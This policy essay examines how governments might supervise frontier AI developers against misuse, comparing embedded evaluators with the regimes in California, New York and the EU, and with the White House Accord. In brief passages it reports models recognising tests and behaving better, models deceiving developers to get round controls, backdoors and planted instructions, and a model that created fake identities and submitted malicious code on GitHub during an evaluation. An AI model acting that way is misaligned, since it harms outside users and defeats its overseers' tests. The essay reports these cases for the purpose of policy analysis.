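Wills proposes a ban on activities such as training very large models without supervision, so developers would need permission that the supervisor could withdraw. *Navigating the Future* (2025), a podcast's summary of the longer article in which Wills sets out the idea, describes a basic version in which a developer that crosses the threshold needs a licence. To keep it, the developer must meet a loose standard such as being "safe and responsible", report regularly and give the supervisor extensive access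 to information.

The supervisor would first learn about the developer's activities, safety measures and test results from those reports. If something looked wrong, it could investigate further. Wills stresses that this would cover models used only inside the company, which also matter for misuse because some have no safeguards.

Suppose a supervisor learns that a developer can't say which contractors have access to an unreleased model. The supervisor might begin with informal advice, perhaps describing how another company tracks access. If nothing changed, it could order the developer to draw up a list, and then delay the model's release until the list existed. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* also proposes letting supervisors order changes to a model or undo a release. Revoking the developer's licence would be the last resort.

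The article sets three conditions for giving officials this much discretion: no other kind of regulation can do the job, the goal matters more than the risks of discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal. On the first condition, *Navigating the Future* argues that lawsuits are inadequate because a victim may be unable to prove which AI system caused the harm, and because a criminal user, rather than the developer, directly caused it. A catastrophe could also cost more than the developer is worth. Insurers may underprice such rare losses, and private auditors may be lenient with the few clients they have. Fixed rules are hard to write because most of the expertise is inside the companies and the technology changes quickly.

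These arguments are convincing for a frontier model that might help someone build a weapon, but much less so for stolen keys. A law could require AI providers to set a default spending cap or to tell customers about a breach within a few days. A regulator could enforce either rule without sitting in on a company's meetings. By Wills's own test, ordinary rules should handle a good part of the damage from stolen access, and supervisors should spend their time elsewhere.

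Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large AI developers as companies instead of particular models or uses. This suits misuse well, since weak vendors, careless staff and slow responses are company problems. But it leaves out hosts, which run other people's models. Intruders at one host, Fireworks AI, reached unfinished weights and customers' keys in October 2026. A supervisor could tell developers to check their hosts, but no developer answers for a host that mostly runs open-weight models. The law would therefore have to name large hosts separately.

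### Teams that stay with one company

In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank groups, or 120 to 160 people in total. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Both arrangements are expensive, and they make sense only when accidents could do great damage and there are few companies to watch. Between three and six American companies build the most advanced AI models, so teams the size of the Federal Reserve's would need 45 to 120 people in total.

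An AI supervisor could work mostly from its own offices, reading data that companies send it, and visit them for work that should be done on site, such as examining weights. Nuclear inspectors have physical equipment to look at, but British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices. Large banks send them some figures every day and others weekly, monthly or quarterly, and reading these takes up most of the supervisors' time.

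The main argument for continuous attention is speed. The forum members had reportedly been using Mythos Preview for two weeks when the press found out. An inspector who came once a year on a random day would have had about a 4% chance of arriving during that time, and one who came every quarter about 15%. Either inspector would still have had to notice something the company had apparently missed. Daily figures on who was using the model would have given a supervisor a better chance, though a handful of users is easy to overlook.

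A team that stays with one company also learns how it works, including who really makes decisions and which warnings people ignore. It can ask a manager why they accepted a risk, and tell whether the answer is good. Bank supervisors usually start by checking whether a bank has a sound process for managing risk, and examine the underlying data only on important questions or when they suspect the bank's summary is misleading. The same order would suit AI supervisors, since even 20 people could not read all of a large developer's logs.

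A supervisor who knows one company well can miss patterns that span several companies. Bank supervisors made this mistake before the 2008 financial crisis, and afterwards they did more "horizontal" examinations, which look at one subject across several banks. AI supervisors would need these even more, because distillers and resellers spread their accounts across several developers. A supervisor could demand the data from all of them, which would avoid the antitrust worries that keep developers from sharing information with each other.

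### Seven tools and five routes

Each cell below gives what a tool would reveal or prevent, followed by its blind spot.

| Tool | Stolen weights | Stolen access | Copied capabilities | Hijacked model | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Thefts the company has noticed; blind to quiet ones | How intruders got in and how long they stayed; blind to use that looks normal | Campaigns that hit several companies; blind to small ones | Attacks with visible damage; blind to a dormant backdoor | Attackers the company caught; blind to those it missed and to downloads |
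| Security inspections and test attacks | Ways to reach and copy the weights; can't match a top state's effort | Unprotected addresses and keys that open too much; blind to vendors outside the test | Whether the company can link related accounts; blind to new tactics | Whether planted instructions work; blind to attacks nobody tried | How many test attackers the monitors miss; blind to downloads |
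| Vendor inventories | Every host that has a copy; blind to unrecorded copies | Which keys to cancel after a breach; blind to a vendor's unlisted suppliers | Which resellers carry traffic; blind to unauthorised ones | Where training data and tools came from; blind to poison in a trusted batch | Platforms that stand between developer and user; blind to what their users ask |
| Live data feeds | Unusual outgoing data; blind to theft hidden in normal traffic | Sudden jumps in use; blind to a few careful users | Patterns across companies; blind to copiers who vary their methods | Strange behaviour by many agents; blind to agents on other servers | Rising numbers of flagged requests; blind to harm split into innocent tasks |
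| Staff interviews | Skipped precautions and worries about insiders; blind to a good liar | Shared logins and ignored warnings; blind to what no employee knows | Whether the company itself copied a rival; blind to rivals abroad | Unreviewed changes to data or prompts; blind to a conspiracy at the top | Pressure to loosen filters; blind to the users |
| Pre-release tests | How much harm a thief could do with the model; blind to weak security | How tightly to restrict access; blind to leaked keys | Whether hidden reasoning leaks out; blind to the collection of ordinary answers | Resistance to known attacks; blind to a backdoor without its trigger | What help the model gives once its refusals are gone; blind to better tools that come later |
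| Orders to stop | Can halt a risky transfer; can't recall a stolen copy | Can close accounts and cancel keys; useless until someone notices | Can cut off the copying accounts; can't reach a new model abroad | Can shut down an agent; can't undo what it did | Can suspend a service or keep weights private; can't withdraw a download |

Incident reports are the cheapest tool, and probably the first that a new supervisor would use. But a company can report only the misuse it knows about, and one that looks harder will report more. Punishing companies for reporting many incidents would encourage them to look less hard. A supervisor would do better to ask how long each incident lasted before anyone noticed, and how long the company then took to stop it. Fireworks took a month to tell customers that its October breach involved models, and a supervisor could have pressed the company about the models'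 involvement in the first week.

Test attacks can reveal what incident reports leave out. With a supervisor's permission, testers could open 100 accounts and imitate known kinds of misuse, without telling the monitoring staff. If the company caught 60, its catch rate for those attacks would be about 60%, give or take ten percentage points. The rate for real criminals might be lower, because they invent methods the testers haven't thought of. The estimate would still be much better than anything people outside the companies have now, and repeating the test would show whether the monitoring was improving.

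Live data feeds would be less useful for supervising AI models than they are for supervising securities trading. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that American securities firms belong to, monitors trading through automated reports of every transaction. This works because every trade has a price, a quantity and a time, so the reports all have the same form. Conversations with an AI model have no such form, and few people would want the government to hold everyone's. A sensible feed would contain figures such as the number of new accounts, flagged requests and failed logins, and the volume of data leaving the servers that hold the model's weights. The supervisor could ask for particular records when a figure looked odd.

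Pre-release tests, which get the most attention, come late in a model's development. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem started much earlier. Some of the worst risks may arise while only the company's own staff use a model. Other risks depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover everything it runs. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

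Apollo is mostly worried about models that escape control, but its point about procedures applies at least as well to misuse. Testing the Mythos Preview model itself could not have revealed that outsiders would guess its address, but a vendor inventory and a few hours of test attacks might have.

A supervisor can't stop what it hasn't found, so orders to stop depend on all the other tools. The useful orders are narrow ones, such as cutting off one reseller, cancelling a vendor's keys or taking away an agent's internet access for a week. These cause honest customers little trouble, so a supervisor could issue them on incomplete evidence. Closing a service that millions of people rely on would require much better evidence, and the attacker might be finished before the supervisor had it.

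### Six evaluators at Anthropic, four organisations at OpenAI

Companies have begun to give outside evaluators access without waiting for a law to require it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team's six members have company equipment and a workspace. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

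METR had already been working inside Anthropic since August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

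The best available evidence of what inside access can achieve concerns the speed of AI research, which has little to do with misuse. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR, which could read both versions, calculated from the private one that a leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report could not have known how close this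 judgement was.

Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning, though. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions, say that there were redactions and explain which findings depended on the redacted material. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, likewise reports that Anthropic has no veto over publication. Anthropic said it made the cuts because the material could help other developers go faster, which is believable but hard to test without seeing the material.

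On November 27, a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied a week later that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information, and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Each organisation in its pilot has a defined task and sees what OpenAI agrees the task needs, which can include source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the choice of organisations.

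| Evaluator | Task and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments; six people with employee-like access | Its conclusions, without a veto; Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers; six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its monitors missed | Its assessment, with redactions and a possible delay |
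| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of the company's own alignment tests; six weeks on site | Findings for the company and the public |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions its staff will work under.

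That rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it seriously handicaps anyone investigating misuse. An employee may be the only source who can reveal that managers ignored a warning about a reseller. A bank examiner who heard something similar could demand the emails, but Apollo can only tell the public that it asked for confirmation and did not receive it.

The four OpenAI pilots are about models that misbehave on their own, not about thieves, vendors or criminal customers. The same kind of access would be very useful for studying misuse, but the companies would have to agree to give it, and they choose the subject.

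Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

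Gyges wrote this in September, and the November report is evidence against part of it, since METR publicly disagreed with the company about the early-warning threshold. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also states that the organization accepts no payment for its assessments, only access and free use of models. But Gyges is plainly right about authority. If METR found that strangers were using an unreleased model, it could tell Anthropic and, within limits, the public, but it could not order Anthropic to cut them off, fine it for being slow or prevent the next release. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would have no legal right to come back.

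A supervisor would have that right, and would see the evidence that companies remove from public reports. The public might see no more than it does now, because supervisors also promise confidentiality to get cooperation. But a parliamentary committee could at least, in private if necessary, question an official who had read everything and did not need the company's goodwill.

### Who would do the job, and how badly could it go?

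Some supervisors come to share the industry's view of itself after years of working with the people they supervise. Others go easy on a company that may later offer them a job at several times their salary. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* suggests moving supervisors to another company at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised, and involving more than one agency in supervision. It also recommends horizontal examinations, which review several companies on the same issue and so make it harder to treat one of them gently.

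These remedies come from banking and would fit AI awkwardly. AI models can be out of date within months, so the moves would have to happen more often than every five years, and each move would lose some of the knowledge a dedicated team is meant to build. A wait of several years would harm an AI specialist's career much more than a banker's, because AI skills go out of date so fast, and many good candidates would refuse the job. A shorter wait on full pay would cost the public more but might keep the better people.

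Hiring is the obvious practical problem. Wills concedes that governments are often unwilling to match the industry's salaries, but hopes that some people will accept less for the chance to make decisions that matter. An agency of 45 to 120 people would need only dozens of specialists, which makes hiring easier. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face also says that access is of limited value without expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes, which cites TechCrunch.

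Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so even a brilliant auditor has no standard to audit against. This is a strong objection to a supervisor who certifies models as safe, but a weaker one to a supervisor who concentrates on misuse. Competent people can already measure how many people can reach the weights, how quickly a company cancels a stolen key and how many test attackers it catches.

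A supervisor who can delay a release on a judgement call could favour one company over another, or punish one whose chief executive had annoyed the government. Companies also might not know what they had to do to comply. Wills accepts both dangers, and also that overzealous officials might hold up useful products. Using fixed rules wherever they work would partly address these problems. Where discretion is still needed, a legislature could require written reasons for every formal order and make urgent orders expire after a few weeks unless the supervisor renewed them before a court. Informal advice is harder to control, because a company that fears its supervisor may follow it without any court reviewing it.

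*Navigating the Future* mentions that a supervisor's power is also limited because AI developers can move. A supervisor who pushed too hard might drive a company to a country with looser rules, and the threat alone could make officials timid. The threat is less believable from a company that depends on particular data centres and customers, but a small country would have to take it seriously.

Wills would restrict the supervisor to the most serious risks and leave other problems to the agencies that already handle them. AI affects privacy, discrimination, jobs and elections, and once a government has experts inside the companies, politicians will want them to look at whatever is in the news. Even with Wills's restriction, misuse is a broad subject, ranging from romance scams to biological weapons. The supervisor could leave individual crimes to the police and check only whether the developer's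 controls catch a reasonable share of them.

### A supervisor worth robbing

A supervisor with access to every frontier developer would be a very attractive target for attackers, who already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May it saw attackers search its public systems for weaknesses and try to get internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by accident. That attempt failed, the stolen key worked only for public models, and METR believes nobody reached anything sensitive. It still treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

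The simplest precaution is for supervisors to examine model weights on the developer's premises and machines, so that there is no second copy to steal. OpenAI's agreements provide for a secure on-site environment, and METR's team at Anthropic uses the company's equipment. This makes the examiners somewhat less independent, because the developer runs the computers they work on.

It is harder for the supervisor to leave information with the companies. A spy who obtained a file of incident reports from every developer would learn where each one is weak, yet comparing user accounts across companies requires bringing some data together. The supervisor could reduce the danger by collecting only scrambled versions of payment details and addresses, which are enough to find a match, and by leaving descriptions of unrepaired weaknesses at the companies.

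An evaluator can also cause an accident without being attacked. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body whose job is to make AI safer, was evaluating Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, where much of the world's software is written. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic judged the behaviour severe. No outsider had hijacked the model, so this was a malfunction and not misuse, but it affected a real site whose users had not agreed to take part in the test.

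The institute is not a supervisor and can't order a developer to do anything. A supervisor that tested hacking ability would also have to choose between a sealed network and the open internet. A model in a sealed network can't harm strangers, but it may recognise the artificial setting and behave differently, so testers may never learn what it would do on the open internet. The July evaluation was useful because it exposed behaviour that Anthropic considered severe, but an imitation of GitHub on an isolated machine might have exposed it too, without putting anyone at risk.

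The accident is therefore a good reason to seal off tests of dangerous models, but it gives little reason to stop officials from reading documents, questioning staff or inspecting a company's vendors, since none of these involves running a model. When a supervisor does run tests, it should have to report its own accidents to another body, within the same deadlines it sets for companies.

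## What powers do governments have today?

The European Union comes closest to having such a supervisor. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models and order them to reduce risks. California has a narrower law in force, and a similar one takes effect in New York on January 1, 2027. Both mostly require companies to publish their safety plans and report disasters. The US federal government has so far relied on promises from developers.

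Governments have more power to punish thieves than to punish careless developers. Linwei Ding, for example, was convicted under American laws on espionage and trade secrets. But these laws don't require developers to secure their model weights or to tell anyone if the weights are stolen.

### California holds companies to their own plans

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of any general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) calculations to train. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

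A large developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. In it, the company must explain how it protects "unreleased model weights" from tampering or unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased" probably covers any weights the company has not published, including those of models that customers use through an API, but a court could read it more narrowly.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection, so a company with weak security can comply by describing it accurately in its plan. However, the state can penalise a company that breaks its own plan. If the plan promises that two people will approve any copying of the weights, the company has to keep that promise. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to promise very little.

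SB 53 covers only extreme misuse. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". Romance scams and stolen accounts are far below this threshold. GTG-1002's spying would probably not count, however much damage it did, because people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The automated attacks that Google reported in November fit the definition better.

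The list of incidents that a developer must report is nearly as narrow. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer to get round controls. Theft of weights, or unauthorised access to them, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

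Normally every three months, large developers also send the office a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The office reviews incident reports and may pass them to other agencies. But SB 53 doesn't let the office inspect a company, test a model or order a change.

Employees may fill part of the gap. Staff whose job is to manage these risks can go to the state's attorney general or a federal authority if they have good reason to think the company is creating a serious danger of catastrophe or breaking SB 53. The company is not allowed to punish them for it. A bank supervisor would routinely interview such staff, whereas here the employee has to contact the authorities first.

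Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01%. Smaller developers of frontier models must report incidents too, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

### New York gives the job to its financial supervisor

New York has followed California. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul thought the state's RAISE Act was too vague and signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) are now almost the same as California's, including the condition that a theft of weights must cause death or injury.

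New York's deadline is much shorter. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. The report goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers.

This looks like the bank-style supervision that Wills proposes, but the act doesn't give the department a right to inspect AI developers, as its examiners can inspect banks. The office can require more reports and publications than the act lists. On its own, it can only fine a developer $1,000 a day over a missing or false disclosure statement and collect unpaid fees. For anything else, including a missed incident report, the attorney general has to sue, for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Davis Wright Tremaine credits the department with "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority", which overstates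 its enforcement powers.

The disclosure statement names the developer's main owners and a person officials can contact. A large developer must file one before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. This resembles a licence, except that the act contains no power to refuse or withdraw the statement. The fees may be more useful. Large developers share the office's running costs through them, which should make it easier to pay for specialists.

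### The EU's law and its voluntary code

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's rules on these models said they expected only 5 to 15 companies to be subject to the rules, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

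The list of binding duties is short. Developers should assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115*. A Code of Practice from the European Commission (2025) gives the details. Signing it is voluntary, and companies can satisfy the Act in other ways, but most of the relevant developers have signed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among them.

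Unlike the American state laws, the Code sets a minimum for security, roughly equivalent to RAND's SL3. Signatories must plan for insiders and for outside criminals who have the skill of about ten experienced professionals, several months to work and up to €1 million to spend. They must also plan for any other attackers they expect given the model's capabilities, and for the strongest models these should include states. Measures against insiders include background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to unreleased weights, according to ASIS International's summary. Signatories must also check their training data for signs of tampering, which is one of the few legal requirements anywhere that deals with backdoors.

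A developer doesn't have to protect a model that is less capable than one that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense, since a thief would gain little from such a model. But the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so the duty to protect any given closed model may not last long. Comparing models is also difficult when they have different strengths. A closed model might be worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro overall but much better at biology, which would make its weights worth stealing.

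To prevent misuse, signatories must have safeguards that withstand attempts to bypass them or remove them through further training. They may go ahead with a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable by criteria they have set and justified themselves. By the time of release, they must normally give the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, with no redactions except those required by national security law. Officials should therefore see material that companies leave out of their public reports.

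The Code's deadlines for reporting an incident depend on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

The time limit runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. It must then send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

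The AI Office can do most of what Wills wants from a supervisor. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can request information, get access to models for testing, and order companies to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to The Next Web, the Office can fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

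The Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses a developer's practices and asks for improvements. It turns to formal powers if these fail. As with bank supervision, outsiders can't tell whether the talks are achieving anything.

Formal enforcement began with requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to August 24, 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to September 1 and reports that they went to more than 30 companies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said that requests had covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", all of which bear on misuse.

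Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) describes the Office's more pointed requests to the two companies about incidents in the summer, including the attack on Hugging Face. The Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. One difficulty is that OpenAI's models were in a test environment, while much of the Act concerns models that a company has put on the market. If the companies win that argument, the Office will have much less power over models that only a developer's own staff use.

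The Office may also take a long time to punish anyone. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that under draft procedures, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. Staffing is another constraint. In 2025 the Code's drafters wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, which should be enough to give the American developers supervisory teams like those used for banks.

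| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Main companies covered | Trained a model with over 10²⁶ calculations; revenue over $500 million | The same, if the model is developed or used in New York | Offer a model with systemic risk in the EU, usually one trained with over 10²⁵ calculations |
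| Securing weights | Publish a plan and follow it | Publish a detailed plan and follow it | Adequate security; the Code adds named attackers and specific measures |
| Preventing misuse | Plan for catastrophic risks | Plan for catastrophic risks | Reduce systemic risks; under the Code, don't proceed if they are unacceptable |
| Is stolen weights alone reportable? | No, only with death or injury | No, only with death or injury | Yes under the Code |
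| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million per repeat violation | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |

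### What the White House Accord promises

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should have controls on what its models can do, including help with hacking and with biological or chemical threats. An internal team should check those controls, and so should an outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members should receive all the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

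The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published a timetable it had agreed with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a schedule for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a first meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

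None of this has legal force. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, and Stan notes that the auditors have no set deadline for finishing. The companies also choose their own auditors and write the standards the auditors will check. In Mascellino's account, none of the four layers covers telling the government or the public when someone steals a model.

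Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories, although Amazon publishes the best American open-weight model. Hosts such as Fireworks AI made no promises either.

The Accord could still become binding under California law. If a large developer copies the Accord's promises into the plan that SB 53 requires it to publish, the attorney general can penalise it for breaking them. A company that wanted to keep the promises voluntary would leave them out, so an omission would be some evidence of that intention.

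The administration has another voluntary arrangement, under which the government reviews frontier models. It is harder to assess because its framework, which resulted from an executive order of June 2, 2026, is not public. In a coalition letter of September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. It is reasonable to keep a model's weaknesses secret, but it is hard to see why the review's rules should be secret too.

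The White House has also proposed overriding state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The proposal was not law when AGORA collected it in July, and only Congress or the courts could make it override SB 53. If Congress passed it without replacing the states' rules, the United States would lose its only binding requirements to report incidents involving frontier models.

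### Bills and proposals in Washington

Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on September 24. The bill would create a federal regulator, a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. Penalties could reach $250,000 per violation per day, so a two-week violation could cost $3.5 million. In California, the same conduct would cost at most $1 million, and only if it violated SB 53.

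Anthropic has been circulating its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico published on October 16. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

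The court requirement would protect companies from an official with a grudge, but it would also make the power nearly useless against misuse, because a thief usually already has the model's weights by the time a catastrophe is imminent. Narrower orders, such as one to cut off a careless vendor, would be more useful.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The evaluators would be the most valuable part for dealing with misuse, because a law could give a team like METR's the right to stay. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the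 plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit. This is a fair worry about any law that a leading company helps to write, but rules that applied only to frontier developers would pose little threat to small rivals.

The White House's April memo and the agencies' September advisory on model copying created no new offences or duties. Congress is considering sanctions for distillation, and these could hurt a Chinese developer that wants American customers or chips. But imposing them would require good evidence of who did the copying, and most of it is in the private logs of the accusing companies.

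The current Congress has little time left to pass any of these proposals. It ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce a lapsed bill in the next Congress, but the process starts over. Anthropic's draft and Amodei's list will not be bills until a member of Congress introduces them.

### Britain and China

Britain has an AI Security Institute that tests models, but no supervisor. The UK government has a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI, and in 2024 it promised binding requirements for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems". Until Parliament passes such a law, a developer in Britain has to report stolen weights only if a general law applies, for instance because the thief also took personal data.

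China's plans matter most for open-weight models because Chinese companies publish the best ones. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the news site ifeng. The announcement is a statement of intent and imposes no duties on companies.

The export controls that China proposed on October 16 are more concrete. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some for models and agents. A company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through an app or an API. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, and other open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce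 ministry says that one of its aims is to prevent misuse. But the draft would do little to stop foreign criminals from opening an ordinary account or downloading a published model, which are the two easiest ways for them to get access.

The simplified licence might still matter, because it would give Beijing an easy way to block the release of any new open-weight model it considered too dangerous. The EU could only bar such a model from its own market, and Europeans could still download it from elsewhere.

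### Stolen weights, and nobody hurt

Suppose that on Monday, March 1, 2027, a fictional American developer called Larkspur discovers that someone copied the complete weights of its newest model two weeks earlier. Larkspur has $2 billion in revenue, and the model exceeds every threshold. The company sells it in California, New York and the EU, and has signed the EU's Code and the White House Accord. Nobody has been hurt, and there is no sign that the thief has run the model.

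| Regime | Must Larkspur report the theft? | By when? |
|---|---|---|
| California | No | No deadline unless someone is hurt |
| New York | No | No deadline unless someone is hurt |
| EU, under the Code | Yes, to the AI Office | March 6 |
| EU, for a company that has not signed the Code | Arguable | "Without undue delay", if at all |
| White House Accord | No, though its board committee should hear of it | No deadline |
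| Britain | Not under the voluntary code | No deadline |
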